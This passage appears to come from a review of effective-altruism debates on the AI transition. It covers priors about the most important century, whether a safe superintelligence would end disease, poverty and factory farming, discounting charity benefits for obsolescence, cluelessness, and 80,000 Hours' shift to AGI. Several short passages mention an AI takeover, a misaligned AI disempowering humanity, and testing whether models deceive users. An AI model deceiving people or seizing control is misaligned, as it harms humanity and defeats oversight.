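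*The most important century is not unlikely* takes a different reply from the physicist David Deutsch. If progress has no upper limit, every century is close to the beginning of an infinite series, just as every whole number has more numbers above it than below. Being early would then be neither surprising nor a sign of special importance. This reply requires growth that never reaches physical limits, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's arithmetic about atoms.

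### What changed MacAskill's mind

MacAskill's view had changed slightly by 2020. In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he regretted that the debate had focused so much on priors and said he had become more sympathetic to the idea that growth might speed up this century.

By 2025 he had moved much further. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and gave three reasons why he had been too sceptical. First, people who reasoned from the details of a situation had predicted the spread of COVID, the arrival of vaccines, the price of solar power and the progress of AI better than people who expected broad trends to continue. Second, the evidence about AI had improved, since models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research. Third, investment in AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only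 once, so he expected unusually rapid progress over the next five to ten years.

The track record bears on his old charge of fishiness, that anyone who concluded they were at the hinge had probably reasoned badly, because the people he had in mind turned out to reason rather well. But he judged their record informally, among people he knew, and successes are easier to remember than failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, don't share many of his views. The argument from investment is stronger because it gives a reason why these years should differ from those before and after.

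### Whether plans need the "most important" century

Freddie deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* applies the prior argument much more broadly, against the belief that anything extraordinary will happen in our lifetimes. A life of 100 years covers about 0.03% of a human history of 300,000 years. Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that this calculation is right for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any year, but that inventions cluster in periods with more people and technology. He estimates that about 20% of all proportional economic growth happened in deBoer's lifetime. Based on two past transformations, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he puts the prior chance of another as large in a given lifetime today at about 30%. Two cases are too few to support a reliable percentage, but 0.03% is clearly the wrong starting estimate.

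deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answers that on this reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. They did, and they were right. A weaver in the 1810s who expected machines to transform his trade would have planned better than one who trusted the long average of history. He would have gone wrong only if he had decided that no later period could matter as much.

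Most charities would have reason to revise their plans if the next few decades were unusually important, even if the year 2500 turned out to matter more. MacAskill notes that rapid change can make altruists less influential because it makes long-term plans unreliable. A charity with a twenty-year plan would then have reason to revise it.

Whether the present is the most influential time, or only a very influential one, matters more to people deciding whether to save. MacAskill argued that even if the present is enormously influential, a more influential later time would be a reason to invest. But he accepted that only times the money can reach are relevant. Over 20 years at 5% a year, savings grow about 2.7-fold, so giving now is better if today's opportunities do more than 2.7 times as much good per dollar as those in 20 years. Over 200 years, today's opportunities would have to do about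 17,000 times as much good per dollar as the later ones, assuming the fund kept its money and its purpose.

People who work on AI now ask which years matter most, rather than which century. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that researchers who can already work on preventing an AI takeover have the most influence if the date is early. Funders may have more if it is closer to 2035, because their money has time to grow and new organizations have time to learn to spend it well. The note also suggests that work on making the future better once humans have avoided a takeover has more influence if full automation is more than ten years away.

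## Would a safe superintelligence end poverty, disease and animal suffering by default?

If an aligned superintelligence would cure diseases, end poverty and close factory farms, then making AI safe would be the best work for every cause, even for someone who cared only about malaria or only about chickens. According to *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this argument in an interview with Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme. Patel asked whether Bollard was just trying to make conditions more tolerable for ten years until AI solved the problem. Bollard answered that better technology might make farming even more intensive, and that perfect meat substitutes would still face cultural and political barriers.

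"Safe" here means aligned. Whether a safe superintelligence would solve a given problem depends on four questions:

1. Is a solution technically possible?
2. Is it affordable?
3. Does someone with the power to bring it about want it?
4. Does it reach the people or animals concerned?

A superintelligence would help most directly with poverty, and it would also help with disease if it made the world richer. Even if the AI were aligned, whether animal suffering ended would depend on whoever directed it.

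### Disease

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists what Amodei thinks could follow, including prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers. Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers. A March 2026 commentary on that essay treats the two as complementary, since the abilities that make cures possible also make some uses of biology dangerous.

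The forecast mostly concerns the first question, and a cure found in a laboratory must still be tested, approved and delivered to patients. Suppose a new malaria drug takes five years to discover, seven to test and approve, and eight to reach most of the people who need it. AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the wait from 20 years to 15. Better drugs could also shorten testing, because the number of patients needed for a trial falls with the square of the size of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, though researchers still have to follow them for just as long.

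Delivery may be the slowest part. Routine childhood vaccines are decades old and cost little, and hardly anyone in power objects to them. Yet the Democratic Republic of the Congo has one of the world's largest populations of children who have never received a vaccine. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a $6.1 million grant for teams that take vaccines to these children's communities, so families don't have to travel to distant clinics. Another grant pays for azithromycin, a common antibiotic, for infants in Burkina Faso. In a large trial, giving it to whole populations of young children cut deaths by roughly 14%.

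Lack of money is part of the difficulty even at these prices. Coefficient Giving will now fund health programmes that save a year of healthy life for $100, up from a limit of about $50 earlier in 2026. If the people who control the world's wealth had made such programmes a priority, few would be left to fund at that price.

AI could make medicines easier to deliver, for example by designing vaccines that need one dose and no refrigeration. Eradicating a disease removes the need to deliver medicines for it. Coefficient Giving generally expects that transformative AI, if people navigate it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health and development giving. Of the three problems, disease best supports the claim that safe AI would solve them by default, because almost nobody wants malaria to continue. The main doubt is how long this would take and how many people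 would die in the meantime.

### Poverty

Ending extreme poverty requires no new discovery, since it can be done by giving poor households money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimated that doing this worldwide would cost roughly 0.3% of world output a year. A September 2026 revision, based on household surveys from 34 countries with 76% of the world's extremely poor people, put the cost at $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output. That would reduce the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices, to 1%.

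If officials knew how much every household had to live on, they could top up each poor one to exactly the poverty line of $2.15 a day, for about 0.08% of world output. But surveys typically cover at most one person in 10,000, so officials have to rely on signs such as what a house is made of. Suppose two people live in identical houses, one 20 cents a day below the line and the other 80 cents below it. Officials can't tell who is poorer, so to bring both up to the line they have to give each person 80 cents, spending $1.60 to fill gaps that total $1. Across the 34 countries, the cheapest workable scheme costs four times as much as the shortfall it removes. An AI that could estimate everyone's living standards perfectly might therefore cut the bill by up to three-quarters.

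The cost is small even without that. It equals 0.28% of world output, which the world economy adds about every five weeks when it grows by 3% a year, and 0.47% of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The estimate is for what is technically feasible, and political demands could raise the cost. It also leaves out administration, which would cost far less than the transfers themselves, and the effects of such large transfers on the wider economy. Using the newer poverty line of $3 a day would raise the cost by 64%, still less than half a percent of world output.

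The poorest countries couldn't pay to end extreme poverty themselves. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024), from the World Inequality Lab, cites a finding that countries with output below $2,000 per person couldn't raise enough even with a 50% tax on all income above $10 a day. Much of the money would have to come from abroad. Rich countries have the money but aren't willing to send it, and more growth doesn't automatically make them more willing.

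Past experience partly supports the opposite view. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 41% in 1981 to 8% in 2024, mainly alongside economic growth and without transfers on this scale. But that growth raised what poor people could earn, whereas the gains from AI-driven growth might go largely to the owners of computers and software. The World Inequality Lab paper also cites a calculation that, at each country's existing growth rate, growth alone would take more than a century to end extreme poverty. An intelligence explosion might compress that century of growth into a decade, provided poor countries shared in it.

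Growth would also mean that fewer people have to care about extreme poverty for it to end. If world output rose tenfold and the cost of ending extreme poverty stayed the same, that cost would be 0.028% of output, and a small group of very rich donors could pay it without persuading any voters. They would still need governments to allow the transfers, and they would have to remain rich. This seems a good reason to expect that extreme poverty would eventually end in a world with safe superintelligence, but it isn't a guarantee. Amodei himself thinks distributing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort.

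### Would factory farms survive?

A few generous people could end extreme poverty with their own money, but they couldn't end factory farming that way while billions of others wanted to buy the meat. From 23 to 29 March 2026, the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) invited readers to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In *AGI & Animals*, a thread opened by Toby Tremlett (2026), one participant described the final vote as a slight majority for "disagree", with clusters of voters who mostly disagreed or slightly agreed and a large gap around "mostly agree". The voters were forum users who chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what experts in AI or farming think.

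The voters also understood the question differently. One of them, Peter Wildeford, distinguished two readings. On the first, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. On the second, animals do well, for whatever reason, in worlds where AGI has gone well for humans. He was more hopeful about the second, because rapid growth and new technology would probably move society away from factory farming. The first reading matters more to an animal advocate who is considering a career in AI safety.

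In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, a post for the debate, Michael Dickens argues that no plausible world has both transformative AI and factory farms. Either AI progress slows down, because it hits a limit or people stop it, or superintelligence changes society beyond recognition. Animal advocates often imagine instead that AI will make cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, cheap to produce, but that farm lobbies will still get it banned. Dickens thinks they treat AGI as a research tool when it could also do the work of lobbyists, regulators and campaigners. He expects that even AI no smarter than a very clever human would put nearly everyone out of work, and he sees no reason to assume that the politics of 2026 would survive that.

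*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Raising animals is an inefficient way to make food because they waste energy on growing bones and moving around. Vaintrob and West expect some technology, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, to replace farmed animals, just as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons.

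This argument works only if buyers care about the difference in cost. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, another forum post, points out that the robots, cheap equipment and knowledge of biology that would make cultivated meat affordable would also make animal farming cheaper. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of body weight, so growing them from cells would avoid little waste. If a year's supply of meat cost $10 from animals and $10.25 from cells, or the reverse, people with the incomes of millionaires would buy whichever they preferred. Only 13% of today's consumers would prefer cultivated meat, according to a figure cited in the post.

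Its author estimates an 80% chance that AI leads to cultivated meat and a 40% chance that, if so, cultivated meat or something similar makes up most meat production, which gives a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. A more optimistic blogger had used 80% and 70%, which gives 56%. Nobody has good evidence for either the 40% or the 70%, and the author admits that the 40% is based on intuition. The author also suggests that farms might become much more humane, because treating animals well would cost very little in a very rich world. But people today turn down many improvements that would cost them almost nothing.

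Law is a further obstacle. Several American states have banned cultivated meat, as have Italy and Hungary. In *Cultivated meat isn’t necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, Hannah McKay of the research group Rethink Priorities sets out what would have to go right, with example probabilities that she doesn't offer as forecasts. They are 95% for solving the science, 85% for manufacturing at an affordable price, 50% for faster regulators, 40% for weaker political opposition and 70% for acceptance by consumers:

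0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11

Multiplying the five probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, as McKay acknowledges. They probably aren't, because a society that AI had changed enough to overturn the bans would probably have faster regulators too. If the steps were as closely linked as possible, the combined chance would be 40%, the smallest of the five probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* also predicts that institutions and consumers will be the main constraint if AI succeeds at the research.

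McKay and Dickens are largely talking about different stages of AI. McKay considers systems at about the level of human experts, with governments and supermarkets still working much as they do now, because she thinks people can make useful plans for that case, while Dickens is thinking about what comes after. Kevin Xia, another voter in the debate, thought factory farming was more likely to disappear incidentally the more extreme the outcome was, but saw no strong reason to expect this in the many milder futures that would also be good for humans. The milder stage could be bad for animals even if it didn't last. McKay warns that if AI made people richer before cultivated meat was widely available, they might buy more farmed meat.

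Part of the dispute is about how many humans would be left to eat meat. In replies to the post with the 32% estimate, someone who works on AI safety wrote that most people in the field expect biological humans to disappear after transformative AI, even in the best scenarios. They then softened this to a world in which some humans survive but are not a major force, much like the Amish today. Factory farms would lose most of their customers in such a world. The post's author had assumed that humans as we know them would still exist, and was surprised that people in AI safety expected otherwise. Anyone who says that safe AI will end factory farming should therefore say whether they expect people to stop eating animals or expect hardly any people to remain.

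### Lock-in and wild animals

An aligned AI could also preserve animal farming that no longer served any purpose. Vaintrob and West give the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which has instructions to buy "surplus" farm products, so raising animals can earn money even when nobody wants the meat. An AI that enforced such a rule could keep farms going after demand had ended. A treaty protecting historical practices might do the same. Vaintrob and West think many such policies wouldn't last, but some might.

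They are more worried about wild animals, which people might keep or spread out of love for nature. Most animals are wild, and nobody has to make a profit from them, so cheaper food would not reduce their hunger, disease and parasites. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, estimates a 30% chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans. He thinks AGI that is good for humans will probably have values close to those of the average person today, who tolerates factory farms and rarely thinks about suffering in the wild. Locking in those values would end the slow growth of concern for animals. If people then settled other planets and took ecosystems with them, they could greatly increase the number of suffering animals.

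His 30% depends partly on his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up no worse off than they are now. For animals, he requires that their lives become meaningfully better than they are now and contain more good experiences than bad. He is very uncertain whether wild animals' lives are now good or bad overall, but leans slightly towards bad. Someone who required only that animals be better off than today would presumably give a higher figure.

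The optimists in the debate relied mostly on abundance. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok* argues that humans care somewhat about animals, and that even 1% of an extremely rich world's resources would be plenty for them. The similar argument about rich donors and poverty is stronger, because money helps a poor family even if everyone else is indifferent. Money for animals can pay for sanctuaries and research, but it doesn't stop people from running farms or seeding planets. Those people would have to agree not to, or governments would have to restrain them.

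Jim Buhler, who voted for 0% agreement because he thinks nobody should rely on either answer, argues that animal farming would probably end if a misaligned AI killed or disempowered humanity. AI safety work would therefore keep farming possible, and Buhler argues that it can't be credited if people later give farming up. His argument doesn't easily apply to poverty and disease, because a misaligned AI would also kill the people who need help.

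### Surviving and flourishing

Solving the problems on today's list might still leave the future much worse than it could be. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, makes this case in a series of essays about what happens if humanity survives. For one of them, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of avoiding extinction or a comparable near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, here as a percentage of the best achievable future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, their product is 8%. Eliminating all the risk would raise S to 100% and the product to 10%. Raising F to 12.5% instead would also raise the product to 10%.

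The result depends on F being low. If F were 90%, the product would be 72%. Eliminating the risk would then raise it to 90%, while making the surviving future perfect would raise it only to 80%. So MacAskill has to show that a future in which humanity survives would probably fall far short of the best one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching a near-best future, or "eutopia", to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and easy to see, or if the crew can navigate well. They argue that the island is small, because a single moral mistake can spoil an otherwise excellent future. For example, a rich and peaceful society might still run factory farms or mistreat digital minds. If the value of a future is the product of five factors, a society that gets 60% of the way on each achieves only about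 8% of the possible value (0.6^5).

People who judge value differently can reject this. Someone who believes that a world without poverty, disease or cruelty would already be close to the best possible will put F much higher once those problems are solved, and will give priority to survival. Others trust humanity to make good choices later. Erich Grunewald argued during the debate week that aligned AI could give people wise advice and help them improve their values, in which case humanity could survive first and work out the rest afterward. That plan fails if someone locks in their values before the advice has any effect.

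According to a summary of *Better Futures*, MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his view. Alignment researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a policy raises F from 10% to 12.5%. He replies partly that work on flourishing is much more neglected than work on survival. He also recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, rather than for one particular ideal. Preventing lock-in would then be one of the first tasks, and nobody would need to know yet what the best future looks like.

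MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that work on F is comparable in priority to work on S. Even people who expect things to go well by default can have reason to work on F. Aidan Kankyoku argued in the debate week that if there is, for example, a 10% chance that AGI could go well for humans but not for animals, advocates should try to reduce it. His post, which the forum selected as one of the week's best, treats animal welfare and alignment as parts of one movement to make AI go well. Whether an extra worker in that movement should focus on animals or on preventing a loss of control depends on how much they could reduce each risk and how bad each outcome would be.

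## How can work in another field be judged by its effect on the AI transition?

Someone who runs a malaria programme or campaigns for hen welfare can apply these arguments by asking three questions about a particular project. Will it deliver its benefits before conditions change? If not, will its effects survive the change? Does it alter how the transition itself goes, for example by making war less likely or institutions stronger? A yes to any of these can be enough to justify a project, and most charities today rely on the first. Even then there may be a reason to hold back, because AI may soon do the same work better or more cheaply.

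### Discounting for obsolescence

Timing is the easiest of these to quantify. In their 2025 review, Vaintrob and West propose that planners estimate the chance that a project's benefits will be obsolete by each future year, and reduce that year's expected benefits accordingly. Either good or bad developments can make a project obsolete. For example, a company's pledge to free hens from cages no longer helps hens if people have stopped eating eggs or the company has collapsed.

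Vaintrob and West apply this to an estimate of what the charity Anima International achieves in Poland, partly by persuading companies to make such pledges. The estimate's curve had the pledges staying relevant for a median of 37 years. Their own curve, which allows for AI, has a median of 9 years. They wrote the review in about three days and call their curve oversimplified, but they feel fairly strongly that animal charities should apply some discount of this kind.

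If the yearly chance of obsolescence were constant, a median of 37 years would mean about 1.9% a year, and 9 years about 7.4%. Vaintrob and West also mention a simpler model that uses 10% a year. With a yearly chance p, and nothing counted after obsolescence, the share of a benefit that still counts in year t is

share kept = (1 − p)^t

Suppose a clinic and a school promise the same total benefit. The clinic's patients feel better in years 1 and 2, while the school's pupils earn more in years 15 to 45. If benefits are discounted by 10% a year, the clinic keeps 90% of its benefit in year 1 and 81% in year 2, or about 86% overall. The school keeps 21% in year 15 and less than 1% in year 45, which averages about 6% over the whole period. The school would have to promise more than 13 times the clinic's total benefit to be the better choice.

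At 2% a year the school keeps 55%, and promising 1.8 times as much is enough. The result also changes if some of the benefit survives. People who can read may be better off in almost any future, even if employers no longer pay them for it. If a share s of the benefit survives obsolescence, then

share kept = (1 − p)^t + s × [1 − (1 − p)^t]

| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Benefit that survives it | Clinic keeps (years 1–2) | School keeps (years 15–45) | School must promise |
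|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 86% | 6% | 13 times as much |
| 10% | one fifth | 88% | 25% | 3.5 times as much |
| 2% | none | 97% | 55% | 1.8 times as much |
| 2% | one fifth | 98% | 64% | 1.5 times as much |

The clinic's figures hardly change, so its supporters don't need a view about AI. The school's figures depend almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can measure. Still, if the school's expected benefit were five times the clinic's, the school would have the higher figure in every row except the first.

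### Where the yearly rate comes from

Forecasts of transformative AI are one source for setting a discount rate. In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, OscarD (2022) converted a researcher's estimate of a 50% chance by 2040 into an annual chance of 3.8%. An expert survey with a median date of 2059 gave 1.9%. GiveWell was then discounting future benefits by 4% a year, and only 1.4 percentage points of that covered upheavals of every kind. Raising the total to 5% would have cut the estimated value of deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would have cut it by about 45%. Deworming is sensitive to the discount rate because much of its expected benefit is higher earnings when the treated children grow up.

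The rate soon becomes outdated. Someone who in 2026 still gave a 50% chance by 2040 would need a rate of 4.8% a year, because the same probability is now spread over 14 years. OscarD also thought a constant rate was crude, and would have preferred to track the chance each year that no major change had happened yet.

Vaintrob and West also suggest the rough rule of ignoring any benefit that comes after ten years. This cut-off is hard to defend for anyone unsure when transformative AI will arrive. A student who replied to *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and thought it silly to ignore all benefits after that year. On those figures, a benefit due in 2040 should still count for three-quarters of its value.

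Michael St Jules, a commenter on OscarD's post, suggested two corrections. First, AI might not affect the poorest countries much until years after it arrived elsewhere, so projects there may deserve a lower discount rate. Second, a child whom a bed net saves this year will still be alive when the transition comes, and might live longer and better because of it. St Jules would therefore discount life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. If a saved child would live another 70 years, counting only the first ten removes six-sevenths of the benefit, while discounting only for catastrophe keeps most of it. The discount therefore reduces the value of projects that raise future earnings much more than the value of projects that keep people alive.

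### Effects that might outlast the change

Lewis Bollard questioned why anyone should count later benefits as roughly zero. In a reply to Vaintrob and West, he sketched six versions of 2050 and asked whether a McDonald's promise to use only cage-free eggs would still matter in each. It wouldn't if no physical humans were left, if food had changed completely, or if people no longer wanted McDonald's. It might if the company survived a radical change, if AGI turned out to be more like the internet, or if nobody built AGI. He didn't think the first three were obviously more likely than the others.

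West answered that even normal-looking futures are probably stranger than people imagine. Companies already feel justified in dropping cage-free pledges when egg prices rise by about 40%, and economy-wide upheaval would give them a stronger justification. He agreed that pledges shouldn't be heavily discounted if AGI is like the internet.

Michael Dickens was more pessimistic than Bollard. He gave about a 65% chance to a future without physical humans and 15% to one where food has been upended, but also 15% to no AGI. On these estimates, the pledge would keep up to 15% of its value in 2050. The model with a 10% yearly chance, starting in 2025, leaves only 7%. So even someone who expects AI to change nearly everything can think that model discounts distant years too heavily, because its constant rate keeps reducing the benefit in worlds where the transition never comes.

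Vaintrob and West would count benefits after the transition if advocates had a specific reason to expect them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes one way effects could last. A government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. A rule about aid, voting or animals in such a constitution might outlive everyone who wrote it. Campaigners therefore have a reason to prefer laws to company promises, though a badly written law would last just as long. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which includes a right not to have one's genetic structure disrupted. Locking in that right might prevent people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain.

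Forethought's essay is about effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, but a school or clinic only has to keep helping its pupils or patients for some decades after the AI transition.

### Changing how the transition goes

People outside AI research have work to do before the transition, partly because superintelligence might not shorten some delays much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties take years to negotiate and that politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years. Whoever holds these jobs when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it. Countries are also likely to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

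The difficulty is showing that a project affects the transition enough to matter. Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of making a country's courts independent, and independent courts would lower the chance of an AI-assisted coup there by one percentage point. The programme then lowers the chance of a coup by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. That could be excellent value in a country that leads in AI, but negligible in one with little influence over it. A malaria charity could also claim to improve the transition, since richer societies seem to fight less and spend more on safety, but its effect on relations between the United States and China is presumably tiny.

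Vaintrob and West reject some people's argument that the stakes are so high that even a minute effect is worth paying for. Without a concrete reason to expect a good effect, they think a bad one is about as likely, and the enormous stakes multiply both.

### Work that AI may soon do better

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist's search for drug candidates by hand will matter only until then, because AI's output will far exceed the chemist's. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to build expertise in it now.

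The same expectation can make other work more urgent. If AI produces many more candidate drugs, the bottleneck becomes clinical trials and regulators, which countries need years to build up. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call with $10–30 million to spend, invites research on whether health funders should put less into areas that AI might speed up and more into likely bottlenecks. Gathering good data is another example, because it could make AI useful in a field sooner. So besides asking whether AI will transform medicine, a funder needs to know whether a project competes with what AI will do or supplies something AI will need.

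### When nobody knows whether an effect is good or bad

A stronger state might regulate AI well, or it might use AI to watch its citizens. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about consequences "cluelessness", and it is a problem for any attempt to score projects by their effect on the transition.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cases of uncertainty about an act's consequences. In a simple case, such as helping a stranger across the road, the act might accidentally lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do so just as easily. She thinks it is fine to treat such accidents as cancelling out. In complex cases, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

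*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a complex case with invented numbers. A donor chooses between malaria nets, worth 10 to a child whom they save, and granting a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future people get −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but saving lives affects population growth, so with nets it could be anything from 30% to 80%. The wish is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 in total, and the nets are worth between −60 and 15. The nets are clearly better for the children, but the donor can't tell which option is better overall because nobody knows how saving lives would affect the chance of running out.

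The philosopher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that all attempts to improve the long-run future are in this position. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) describes a competition for replies to him, with up to $50,000 for a decisive one. West commented that objections of this type are among the strongest against his own work. Another commenter, Arepo, saw no problem, arguing that people make good short-term decisions using their best guesses and that a guess that feels arbitrary is still usable. DiGiovanni replied that decisions shouldn't be based on a number chosen over many others for no reason, and that a lack of alternatives doesn't count in its favour.

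If DiGiovanni is right, the problem applies to AI safety as well as to malaria nets. Forethought's essay notes that an AI that took over would probably build its own civilization, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run has to judge that civilization worse than a human one. Someone who thinks such comparisons are impossible to make can't use the far future to rank AI safety above global health.

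Kollin and colleagues suggest bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In their example, this leaves 10 against 1, so bracketing favours the nets. They think it also favours helping people in the near term. Its main flaw is that it can rank three options in a circle, each better than the next, though they argue that someone who plans ahead can avoid any resulting loss. Requiring a concrete reason, as Vaintrob and West do, is cruder but easier to apply.

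### Favourite causes that win every test

People who are committed to a cause will be tempted to conclude that it also greatly helps the AI transition. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about effective altruism, calls this pattern suspicious convergence. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares about human welfare, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is also the best way to improve that.

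Lewis's argument is partly statistical. If 100 projects had unrelated scores on two tests, the best project on one test would have a 1% chance of being the best on the other. Good projects tend to do well on several tests, which raises that chance, but seldom enough to make it likely that the same project is best on both. In tennis, for example, a fast serve helps, but the fastest servers are not the best players. Lewis accepts that a biased person can still be right, and that it is much less suspicious to call a project best on one test and fairly good on another. He also admits to having made arguments like Oliver's in favour of work on global poverty.

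His essay suggests a useful check within a single field. If an animal charity says that its main value now lies in its effect on the transition, it should choose the campaigns that affect the transition most. These would probably differ from the ones that help the most hens this year. If the list of campaigns is the same as before, the new argument probably hasn't influenced the charity's choices.

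The same check helps detect relabelling, in which an organisation describes old projects in new language to attract money, as donor governments have done with climate aid. Some plans remain sound even if a transition is expected, so an unchanged plan isn't proof of relabelling. But a charity that asks for money because of AI should be able to name something it would do differently if it expected no transition. Coefficient Giving's call also excludes projects that merely use AI as a tool for health, education or farming, which it funds separately.

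### People who need help now

Many people who work on poverty or disease would object to judging their work by its effect on the AI transition. A child with malaria matters for her own sake, and it seems wrong to value her treatment by how it affects that transition.

Answering the questions about timing doesn't require anyone to do that. Her recovery still counts in full, and the obsolescence discount favours projects like hers over slower ones. The discount reflects only the chance that a benefit will never arrive or would have arrived anyway. It doesn't treat later people as less important, and Kollin and colleagues cite the philosopher Frank Ramsey's view that discounting benefits merely because they come later is indefensible.

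The objection is stronger against scoring every project by its effect on the transition, because so many people might live afterwards that almost any effect on them outweighs one child. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* responds with a version of bracketing that considers the people affected one at a time and leaves out those for whom nobody can tell which option is better. This keeps the child in the calculation but removes most of the far future. Kollin and colleagues reject this version because it can fail to prefer an option that is better whatever happens.

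A donor can also give priority to people alive today without relying on any of this theory. She would still have reason to ask when a project will produce its benefits and whether AI will soon do the same work more cheaply. If the transition comes within a few decades, most of the children she helps will live through it, so a war or a coup during it would harm them too.

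## Should effective altruism be rebuilt around the AI transition?

A charity can revise its plans for the AI transition on its own, but a movement also has to decide what to teach newcomers, which careers to recommend and whom to recruit. In March 2025 the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, through which many people first come across effective altruism, decided to concentrate on AGI. In October MacAskill proposed that the whole movement make the AI transition one of its main missions.

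### 80,000 Hours chooses AGI

Niel Bowerman (2025), the chief executive, explained the decision in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. He thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of his colleagues would have predicted five years earlier, and that people had only a short time to influence it before laws and norms settled. Part of his evidence was a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. A commenter, David Mathers, objected that an AI could meet that forecast's definition of AGI by passing a few tests, such as assembling a model car, without being able to do a job that takes weeks. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre proxy.

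The decision mainly affected new work. Staff would write almost nothing more on topics unrelated to AGI, and would list jobs in other causes only if they met a higher standard. The old articles and career guide would stay online. Staff would choose projects by how much they helped AI go better, not by how much they were about AI, so some work on pandemics still qualified. Bowerman accepted that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security.

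Many of the objectors agreed that AI was extremely important. Zach Groff, who worked on AI full-time, cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if EA hadn't focused on their top cause. He added that an earlier date for AGI doesn't by itself make AGI more dangerous. The commenter Rockwell wanted a separate organisation for AI, because no new project could soon match the existing organisation's thirteen years of trust and search rankings. Rockwell also argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. Staff replied that a new site would take time to find an audience, and that the existing one didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was.

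Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, expected his group to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice, since many of them hadn't chosen a cause. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the change at 80,000 Hours was an improvement, because advisers with strong views about where their advice should lead ought to say so. Another commenter replied that an adviser can hold strong views and still help a client pursue something else, as most therapists do. Nanda is right that students should know what they are being offered, but they still need other sources of advice. Commenters recommended Probably Good for general advice and Animal Advocacy Careers for work on animals.

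The decision also depends on a forecast that could be wrong. A forum user, untanglerfish, suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broad focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. Bowerman had already said that staff would work out which signs should make them reconsider. AI progress has been faster since then than in early 2025, which supports his view of the timing but doesn't show whether the new focus attracts more useful people than it puts off.

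Other organisations didn't have to follow. Oscar Howie of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and conferences, replied that CEA would remain "principles-first", meaning it would teach people how to compare ways of doing good without giving them a single answer.

### MacAskill's third way

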